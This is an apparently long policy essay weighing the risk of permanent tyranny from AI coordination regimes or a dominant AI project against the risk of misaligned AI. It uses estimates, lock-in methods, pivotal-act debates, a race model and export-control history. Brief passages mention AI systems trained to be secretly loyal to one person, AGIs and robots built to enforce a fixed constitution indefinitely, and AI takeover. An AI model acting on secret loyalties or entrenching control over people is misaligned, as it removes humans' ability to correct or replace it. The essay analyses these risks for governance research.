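Caplan's main contribution is explaining how outside rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. Isolating them could preserve that belief, but the regime would then fall behind freer countries, whose ideas and technology it needs. If it lets them learn from abroad, they see how much better people live there and stop believing. Caplan calls this "the totalitarian dilemma".

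World government would end the dilemma, because the regime could isolate its future leaders without falling behind a rival. Nobody could compare life under the regime with life elsewhere, either. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps dictators with succession. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* likewise warns of an inescapable global tyranny, and doubts that the world's major problems require a world government.

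Herb Kahler replied in a comment on Caplan's 2005 post that a world ruler would also lose the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify extraordinary powers. This is a reasonable point about world government in general, but it is weaker for a body whose purpose is to prevent extinction, because its ruler could cite the danger of AI instead.

Caplan's argument applies only partly to an AI treaty. Under MIRI's draft, every country would keep its own government and army, and the United States and China would remain rivals. Future leaders in either country would still see an alternative abroad. Because the treaty would halt AI development, a captor would also lack the most useful tools of control, at least at first. The captor could restart development on the chips inspectors had gathered, but colleagues might resist or the captor might die before it was complete.

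The danger grows if enforcement gradually turns into government. A coalition that needed to monitor home computers everywhere and punish any country that refused would remove many of the outside rivals that Caplan's argument depends on.

### Three estimates of three different things

Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at 0.3%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger number in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, after asking 272 AI experts about the years to 2030.

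| Estimate | Probability | What has to happen | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | A totalitarian government rules the world for at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | A leader or group uses new technology to gain a decisive advantage and entrench its rule | About a century |
| Saeri and colleagues | 18%, or 11% with mitigations | AI-driven concentration of power causes over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm | Five years |

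Caplan also gave conditional estimates, which are more useful for scoring coordination. His probability drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Part of that 250-fold difference comes from futures in which a totalitarian state conquered all the others, so a world that united peacefully should face a risk below 25%.

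If we spread the risk evenly over the thousand years, 5% becomes about 0.5% a century and 25% becomes about 2.8%. But the risk may be far from even. If AI makes permanent rule possible, much of the danger could come soon after someone builds that AI. And if a world government existed for only part of the millennium, the risk in each century of its rule would exceed 2.8%.

80,000 Hours reached 0.3% by multiplying three guesses. It guessed a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The product is 1 in 320, which it reports as 1 in 330.

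The second guess looks too low. The same page reports that about half the world's countries are autocracies, and lists rulers who spent state money on trying to live longer. If permanent rule became technically possible, someone would very likely attempt it within a century. Raising that guess to 90% brings the total to 1.1%, above 80,000 Hours' upper limit of 1%. The 5% might then need to come down, since more of the attempts would be hopeless.

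The 5% chance of success is the figure that matters most for coordination. 80,000 Hours set it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If a captured world government left no outside world to resist, and the chance of success rose to 50%, the total would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. The geographic scope of the 0.3% is also unclear, because 80,000 Hours counts permanent tyranny in one large country as a form of stable totalitarianism, but the last step of its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals.

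In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave catastrophic harm from power centralization an average probability of 18% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and 11% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. It covered 24 AI risks, and for each one, the participants who claimed expertise in it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

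These percentages do not measure the risk of stable totalitarianism. The study defined power centralization as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to unfair benefits and more inequality. It classed a financial loss of $100 billion or "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic harm, but an authoritarian takeover that destroyed democratic institutions as severe harm, one level lower. With such a broad scale, all 24 risks, including toxic content, still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

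Saeri and colleagues recognise that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They didn't ask the experts how much of the 11% was lock-in. The chance of lock-in by 2030 would be about 0.6% if it made up a twentieth of that figure, and 5.5% if it made up half. The experts also chose their own areas of expertise, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it.

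Someone could therefore accept the 11%, the 5% and the 0.3% without contradiction, and the 5% is not a meaningful compromise between the other two.

### The risk under a coordination regime

Of these numbers, only Caplan's 25% is conditional on anything like coordination. Scoring coordination requires the probability of lasting tyranny given that the coordination regime exists and works.

A simple calculation starts with the chance that somebody captures the regime in any one year. If it is 0.2%, the chance that the regime avoids capture for a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of capture is about 18%. If a quarter of captures become permanent, the risk of permanent tyranny is about 4.5%. (This counts only the first capture. If people restored the regime after each temporary one and it remained just as vulnerable, the risk would be 4.9%.)

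The 0.2% is only an illustration, since nobody has a record of captured AI inspectorates. The one-quarter chance that a capture becomes permanent is easier to examine, because it depends on rivals, resistance and succession. It could be a quarter, for example, if no outside rivals remain, internal resistance fails half the time, and the captors solve succession in half of those cases. If strong rivals survive instead and bring down four out of five captors who overcome the other two obstacles, only 5% of captures become permanent, and the century's risk falls from 4.5% to 0.9%.

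If a quarter of captures were permanent, the risk of a permanent one would grow to about 11% over 300 years, but the yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant for that long. It might fall as courts and inspectors gained experience, or jump once AI could replace the staff whose refusal would otherwise stop a coup.

"Permanent" also needs a definition. According to Ord, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it eventually ends. If those chances remain, it is a dark age. By this standard, even Caplan's thousand-year regime might not be an existential catastrophe. Most captures in the calculation above are dark ages, which have a total probability of 13.6% over the century. They add nothing to h, although they could kill many millions of people.

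The 4.5% is also only part of h, which includes any other routes that coordination opens.

### Comparing tyranny with misaligned AI

In a recent study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17% under existing practices and 9% with mitigations, compared with 18% and 11% for power centralization. These differences are too small to rank the two risks, because the 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from 12% to 25% and largely different groups of experts rated each risk. Experts gave 21.5% to a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which includes some harm from misaligned systems.

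We can infer little about extinction or permanent tyranny from the resemblance, because a million deaths would be enough for either score. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. They also cite an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, from a tournament published in 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and forecasters might answer differently today.

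The comparison therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of misalignment one accepts. Someone who puts the risk of a misalignment catastrophe this century at 20%, and expects coordination to reduce it to 5%, would gain 15 percentage points and give up 4.5 to tyranny. For someone who starts at 5% and expects a reduction to 1%, the gain is 4 points, slightly less than the loss. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk of destruction by AI was probably at least 5%, so their minimum lies close to the point where the illustrative costs and benefits cancel. (Both comparisons leave out any tyranny that would happen without coordination, and treat lasting tyranny as exactly as bad as extinction.)

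Caplan considered the other dangers very small. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of all the disasters in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause. He wasn't convinced that any of the others, including AI, threatened his readers' lives more than air travel did. Given those estimates, his warning that uniting against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats themselves makes sense, but it is much less persuasive to somebody who thinks misaligned AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone.

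Caplan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on his view of AI. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. The one-child policy supports him. But his argument applies to problems that leave people time to notice they were wrong, and a fast AI takeover might not give them that time.

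### Whether coordination would raise or lower the risk of tyranny

So far, the comparison has charged coordination with the whole 4.5%, as if there were no risk of tyranny without it.

But unrestrained competition could also put one group in charge, whether a leading developer or a few insiders who stage a coup. 80,000 Hours describes four ways stable totalitarianism could come about, and only one of them centres on international institutions becoming too powerful. In the others, one state dominates the world, somebody uses AI to overthrow a democracy, or an existing dictatorship makes itself permanent. A treaty that prevented anyone from gaining a large lead in AI would make world domination harder, and might hinder the other two.

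The experts in the Delphi study also described pressures that could concentrate power even without a treaty. Large developers benefit from economies of scale in computing, and can turn commercial success into political influence. As AI replaces human workers, strikes and consumer boycotts may no longer restrain the people at the top. One expert noted that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

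The 18% estimate for power centralization assumes that organisations and governments continue their existing practices, so it belongs in r, the risk without the defeater. A critic of coordination therefore can't cite it as a risk that coordination would create. The experts thought that trying to reduce AI risks would lower the figure to 11%. This is weak evidence that a worldwide halt would lower it, since Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague and few of the experts are likely to have had a halt in mind.

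The opposing argument is that competition doesn't always produce a winner. If several countries stay close in capability, each remains an outside rival to the others, and outside rivals ended many of the worst regimes. Coordination could reduce the number of independent powers just when the world needed them. It would also expose people to the risk of capture for as long as it lasted, whereas a race might be over in a decade.

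Whether coordination raises or lowers the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a decisive lead is and what the leader would do with it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the race produces a clear winner, and a 20% chance that the winner establishes a permanent tyranny. The risk of tyranny without coordination is then 6%, so a century of coordination with a 4.5% risk would lower it. If the chance of a clear winner is 10%, the risk without coordination is 2%, and coordination would more than double it. The two risks are equal when the chance of a clear winner is about 23%. Someone who accepts 80,000 Hours' 0.3% as the risk without coordination should expect coordination to multiply it by about 15.

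Nobody can estimate the chance of a decisive AI lead well enough to settle whether coordination would raise or lower the risk of tyranny, but the effects of different forms of coordination are easier to judge. A treaty that leaves several armed and independent states, each able to inspect the others and to withdraw, preserves most of what brought down past regimes and makes a decisive lead less likely. It may well reduce the risk of tyranny on balance. If coordination gave one authority control of both enforcement and the only advanced AI, anyone who captured that authority could use the AI to suppress resistance and solve the problem of succession, with no rival left to stop them. This would probably increase the risk of tyranny, and only a large reduction in the danger from misaligned AI, or from another threat that coordination was meant to address, could justify it.

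## How stabilization by a leading project could make bad values permanent

Even without a treaty, one authority could end up controlling both enforcement and the only advanced AI. Under stabilization by a leading project, a company, country or coalition would reach that position by getting far enough ahead of everyone else.

*AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a leading AI project could become a world government in all but name. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. If AI can do AI research, progress may become so fast that a small lead turns into an overwhelming one. The leading project might then raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage its rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. They think a private company is less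 likely to get that far than a government-led project, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can take it over.

To keep the world safe, the project would have to find secret AI development anywhere, stop it by force and prevent anyone from catching up. But people who wanted to change the project's rules or replace its leaders might need computing power and AI that the project did not control, and the project would have trouble telling a reformer's AI from a dangerous one. Its leaders could therefore become almost impossible to remove, even if they did not want to oppress anyone.

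Well-meaning rulers might also think they have a duty to stay in power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that "not locking in your values might seem morally reckless", since a fascist regime could come next. Rulers who believed that relaxing control could cause extinction would have an even stronger reason to keep it. But rulers with good intentions can still make moral mistakes. A well-meaning government able to lock in its values in 1800 might have permanently excluded women from politics.

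### How AI could enforce the same goals for millions of years

*Lock-in* is a state in which nobody can in practice change the world's values or institutions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make lock-in possible by solving the problem of succession and keeping institutions from drifting. They define the term more broadly, as any event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.

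MacAskill restates their method for a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Let the AGI run the country, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
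4. As the working AGIs learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. This would be like letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about technical feasibility, not a forecast.

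### Testing the assumptions

The argument is strongest on storage. Suppose the rulers keep three copies of the constitution, and each copy has a one in a million chance of an error in any given bit before the next check. Correcting each bit by majority vote fails only if at least two copies have that bit wrong. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per bit, and more copies would make it smaller. This assumes that errors are independent. An insider who could alter every copy would defeat the system, much as one accident cut all three hydraulic lines of a DC-10.

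Preserving the meaning of a constitution is harder than preserving its text. A rule that protects "persons" doesn't settle whether a digital mind is a person. The AGI would have to decide, so the rulers would also be locking in its judgment on questions they had never considered. Reloading the original AGI would help only if it understood the present, and it might have to learn about the present from the systems it was meant to check.

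The method depends on alignment, as does a dictator's plan to rule through AI after his death. If the project accidentally gave its AGI the wrong goals, the copies would preserve those goals as reliably as the right ones. The project would also need reliable ways to inspect an AI's goals. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if future systems resemble today's machine learning, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

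The arrangement can be permanent only if nobody outside it can overthrow it either. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, but not necessary for permanence. Two countries, for example, could have AI enforce a permanent treaty if each could verify that every military and police AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty.

Assadi gives an example of how such verification could fail. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked innocent but contained a trick. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

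Even an unchallenged government might decay from within. Assadi mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that a world government without competitors would "rot", as firms, legal systems and software seem to do. AI might repair some of the damage, but no institution has lasted close to a million years, so there is no evidence that AI could repair enough for a government to last that long. MacAskill expects new technology to stop disrupting the political order once humanity has discovered essentially everything there is to discover. Until then, any invention could give challengers a chance to take power.

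Finally, the rulers have to want permanence. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power or reconsider their values, but many past rulers purged their opponents and entrenched their ideologies. AI could also make entrenchment much less unpleasant to carry out. If rulers can choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps eventually of children, later generations may sincerely approve of the regime. It would then need no secret police, and a lack of visible oppression would not show that people were free to change their society.

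These points make lock-in plausible if alignment works, but they don't show that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weak points of that argument in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes). He described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody can yet test their method on an AGI.

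### How ten years in power could become permanent

Rulers wouldn't need the technology for permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, then uses those years to secure the next 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and the periods start at a decade and double in length. They then have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. But if every decade carries a 10% risk, their chance of lasting 500 years is about 0.5%. So the danger depends less on how secure the rulers are at first than on whether their yearly risk of losing power falls as they stay in power.

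Emergency measures could start this process. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to give leaders good reasons to secure their power temporarily, for example with widespread surveillance to stop people from making bioweapons. Leaders could also expect to live much longer, which would make staying in power more attractive even to those without an ideology.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He gives no calculation for this figure, which is a personal judgment. A lock-in of good values would also reduce the variance, so the figure isn't an estimate of h. To estimate h, an analyst needs the chance that stabilization leads to lock-in and the chance that the locked-in values waste most of the future. If those were 40% and 25%,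 this route would contribute 10%.

### Locking in a procedure for changing values

A project could try to avoid permanent error by locking in a procedure for revision rather than particular values. National constitutions such as Germany's lock in both. The German parliament can amend most articles by a two-thirds majority but may not abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

The choice of procedure still affects the outcome. MacAskill and Hadshar consider how to allocate votes in a coalition that might become a world government. If every person had one vote, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. They therefore prefer fixed voting weights for countries, but concede that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Either rule could determine who governs centuries later, even though neither includes moral values.

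The most ambitious version is the *long reflection*, which Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill has also supported. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best, avoiding irreversible choices until it had an answer. A leading project could provide the security this requires and leave the decision to everyone.

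But somebody has to run the reflection, and they could determine its result. They would choose who took part, which experiments in living were too dangerous to allow and when to end the discussion. If AI advisers summarized the arguments, whoever trained the advisers could influence every participant. Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible change would itself require very strong control over the world, since many small changes add up to irreversible ones.

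Supporters can reply that no arrangement is neutral, since leaving the future to competition also favours some values, and that reflection with many independent centres would be harder to steer than reflection with a single organiser. This is a good argument against refusing to reflect at all, but it doesn't justify trusting a project that has just disarmed its critics. MacAskill himself thinks moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, which a dictator can avoid. It may also depend on new generations whose elders haven't designed them to agree.

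### Whether to merge Western AGI projects

Governments could also deliberately create a leading project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar compare a single project, probably American-led, with several competing ones.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies. Combining their computing power might also extend the American lead over China. A bigger lead would leave more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. The merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection.

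Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these benefits would be large. China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project down. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might refuse to pause even with a comfortable lead. Regulation could restrain companies even while they compete, and competition sometimes helps safety because rivals look for faults in one another's systems.

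They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project could later drop that policy, because it wouldn't have to sell good products to survive, as a company with competitors does.

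Their best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain and call the analysis a rough research note. That guess depends heavily on regulation being able to restrain several projects at once, and the case for a merger would be much stronger if regulation failed. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralization, says that decentralized development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

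A multinational project might avoid some of the danger. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if the first AGI project could become a world government, it is better for several democratic governments to control it, because if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a crude measure of moral diversity, but it supports their view that avoiding autocracy matters more than including every country. Excluded countries would still have a reason to steal the models or attack the project, so the coalition would need to share its benefits with them and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

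### What could happen if nobody is in control

Keeping power divided also has a long-term risk. Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win conflicts over territory. Something similar could happen to digital minds that copy and modify themselves. The most competitive might work without rest, or even lack consciousness if being conscious gave them no economic advantage. *Value erosion* is the possible existential catastrophe in which competition permanently destroys most of the future's potential value.

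Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that groups can safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

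Illustrative values of 70%, 60% and 50% give a minimum of 21%. Lowering it below 1% requires about 79% confidence in each condition, given that the earlier ones fail. Assadi adjusts for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first. If that chance is 20%, the 21% falls to 16.8%.

Competition also helped produce much of what is good in the modern world, so this figure is not yet a probability of catastrophe. If a quarter of evolutionary futures lost most of their value, value erosion would add 4.2 percentage points to r, the risk without the leading project.

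Assadi doesn't conclude that somebody should take charge, because stopping value erosion may be impossible if competitive pressures overwhelm deliberate choices, and a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. Temporary stabilization may therefore only postpone value erosion, while permanent stabilization risks lock-in. But a delay would be useful if it gave people time to develop coordination that doesn't require a single ruler, which Assadi thinks may be more promising than world government.

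### The dispute over pivotal acts

Some AI safety researchers have argued that the first project with sufficiently powerful AI should perform a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, offers melting all the world's graphics processors as an illustration, not a plan.

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argues against planning such acts because the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. Other developers and governments have little reason to trust a laboratory that intends to disable their computers by force, and a good reason to race it. The intention can also damage trust inside the laboratory. Critch wanted the same outcome, an end to the period of greatest danger, but thought many institutions could reach it together. A laboratory with AI powerful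 enough for a pivotal act could instead use that AI to demonstrate the danger and help governments agree on rules.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a leading project would need to perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky expects several other developers to have equally dangerous AI within a couple of years of the first, and he doesn't expect governments to stop them all in time. He also argues that any AI powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe would also be dangerous. Defenders add that a pivotal act need not settle humanity's values, because the project could perform one limited task, such as destroying the chips used to train AI, and leave the rest to everyone. But people would still know how to make the chips, so the project would have to keep its power to stop them from rebuilding.

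Much of the disagreement is about r, the risk without an attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and success would reduce the total risk to 15%. Someone who puts r at 95% should accept up to 8.9 percentage points of added risk from failure. Failure can't add more than 5 points to a 95% risk, so on those numbers the attempt is always worth making. Someone who puts r at 30% can accept only 1.7 points, and the hostility that Critch describes could easily add more. Critch's objection also applies before any attempt, because a publicly known plan could raise the risk even if the laboratory never got far enough ahead to act. MIRI's recent proposals, including the draft treaty, rely on agreements between governments instead.

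### Signs that stabilization is temporary

A leading project would probably describe itself as being in control only temporarily, whether or not it intended to give up control. So outsiders would need to look at what happens when its mandate ends, who can refuse to extend the mandate, and whether critics can organise.

An expiry date would be harder to enforce on a leading project than on the parties to a treaty. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent for an interim arrangement. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973, which reduced American control. But the United States needed partners to run a worldwide satellite network. An AI project with a decisive lead might not need partners, so the expiry would have to be built into its systems. For example, its military AIs could be designed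 to stop obeying the project after a fixed date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

Several independent parties should be able to block an extension and enforce their refusal. A government that depends on the project for its computing power, weapons and advice could not enforce a veto. A veto over relaxing control, as in the MIRI draft, would instead make lock-in more likely.

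Besides freedom of speech, critics need access to AI advisers that the project did not train, and insiders who expose secret loyalties need protection. The project should also not make decisions whose effects would outlast its mandate, such as designing future citizens to agree with it or allocating other star systems. MacAskill warns that whoever first claims a star system might hold it indefinitely if defence is much easier than attack.

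The clearest warning sign of lock-in would be that the project became harder to remove from power each year. If it kept postponing its handover date while its rivals lost their remaining chips and soldiers, it could be approaching lock-in even if it had kept every formal promise so far.

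## Restrictions that shift AI development or speed up a race

Stabilization requires one developer to pull far ahead of the rest. A partial restriction can instead narrow the gap between developers, because it slows those it binds while the others catch up. If one country limits training, the first very powerful AI may come from a developer elsewhere that spends less on safety. This movement of restricted AI development to developers or countries outside the restriction is called *displacement*.

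*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) predicted that if Western countries paused AI development, illegal labs would rent hardware in countries that hadn't. The researchers who cared least about safety would take remote jobs with foreign labs. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to overtake the countries inside it, and legal labs would look for loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. Belrose assumed that AI progress outside the pause would continue somewhat more slowly. The objection could therefore hold even if a pause slowed AI down, because slower progress led by developers who care less about safety could still be more dangerous.

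### How much a delay has to achieve

Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds very powerful AI first, and a careless one has a 30% chance. Without a restriction, the careless developer arrives first in 20% of futures, so the total risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

If a restriction mainly slows the careful developer, and the careless one now arrives first half the time, the total risk rises to 20%. The restriction also allows more time for safety research. The delay must cut both developers' risks by 30%, to 7% for the careful one and 21% for the careless one, to bring the total back to 14%.

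A delay that helps only the careful developer can't offset the added risk here, even if it makes that developer perfectly safe, because the careless developer alone contributes 15 points, more than the original total. It therefore matters whether the careless developer adopts the safety methods that others discover during the delay. A smaller shift toward the careless developer is easier to offset. If the delay cuts both risks by 15%, the restriction lowers the total as long as the careless developer's chance of arriving first stays below about 32%.

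Displacement could also make the careless developer more dangerous. If working in secret raised its risk from 30% to 40%, the total risk under the restriction would be 25%, and the delay would have to cut both developers' risks by 44% for the restriction to break even.

A restriction that misses an important developer is a failed attempt at the defeater, so the 20% belongs in f. Suppose a restriction that bound everyone would reduce the risk from 14% to 5%. Failure adds 6 points and success removes 9, so the attempt is worth making only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. If the delay from a failed attempt cut both developers' risks by a fifth, f would be 16% and the threshold would fall to about 18%.

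### A model of an AI race

The example treats each developer's carefulness as fixed, but competition can also make developers less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how this might happen. The paper first appeared as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. It makes these assumptions:

- n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
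- Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The *enmity*, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

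A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

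s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
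| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Information about capability usually increases the danger too, because a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own, but only when both enmity and μ are low.

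Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing about one another, halving e cuts the risk in the table from 60% to 20%.

In the model, a restriction's effect on risk depends heavily on whom it slows. When everybody's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the risk is 40%. A restriction that binds only the leader and halves its lead raises the risk to 70%. A restriction that slows only the runner-up lowers the risk, unless it causes enough hostility to cancel the benefit. Inspections under a partial agreement could also backfire by showing rivals how close they are, which could intensify the race. An agreement that bound everyone and held would avoid this problem because there would be no race.

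But the percentages are not forecasts. The model gives every team the same enmity and makes none careless by temperament, so it can't represent displacement. It also assumes that a team can remove all danger by taking enough precautions. If nobody knows how to align very powerful AI, even a careful team without competitors would be dangerous, and time for research would be worth more than the model implies.

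### Rushing before a restriction and jumping after it

Announcing a restriction in advance gives developers a reason to hurry. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. The United States tightened the controls that October. A lab could also use the 120-day grace period in MIRI's draft treaty to finish a dangerous training run. Applying the training limits immediately would be safer, even if inspections had to start later.

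Developers may also continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret lab can't recruit openly or learn from public criticism, which should slow it down, but outsiders can't check its precautions either.

Ending a restriction can also be dangerous if it has created a *hardware overhang*, which is computing power that developers could not use under the restriction and can suddenly use once it is lifted. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, if a pause left chip development alone, the same spending would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve so quickly that researchers would have little time to find and correct faults in one generation before the next arrived.

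The overhang is dangerous because developers would cover several years of progress in a few months. It wouldn't make AI more capable than it would have been without the pause, since developers would have had those chips anyway. Governments could raise the legal limit gradually, but even if they doubled it every year, clearing a sixteenfold backlog would take nearly seven years if chips kept improving at Belrose's rate. Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to such a schedule, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political parties would fight over when to end it.

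The size of the overhang depends on what the restriction covers. If it stops only the largest training runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms, and those will accumulate along with the hardware. A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would leave fewer new algorithms to accumulate.

PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* reports that a search of other technologies found no clear example of an overhang. A reader commenting on the study at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggested that AI might be different because it may be held back by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause, whereas most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself.

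### What export controls did to Chinese AI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the race model, this counts as an attempt to slow the runner-up.

Chinese developers adapted to the controls. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to comply with the first rules, and the United States banned that too a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was access to chips, not money. So the controls constrained DeepSeek, but they also gave it a strong reason to get more out of each chip.

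Other buyers evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants any American slowdown to come with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

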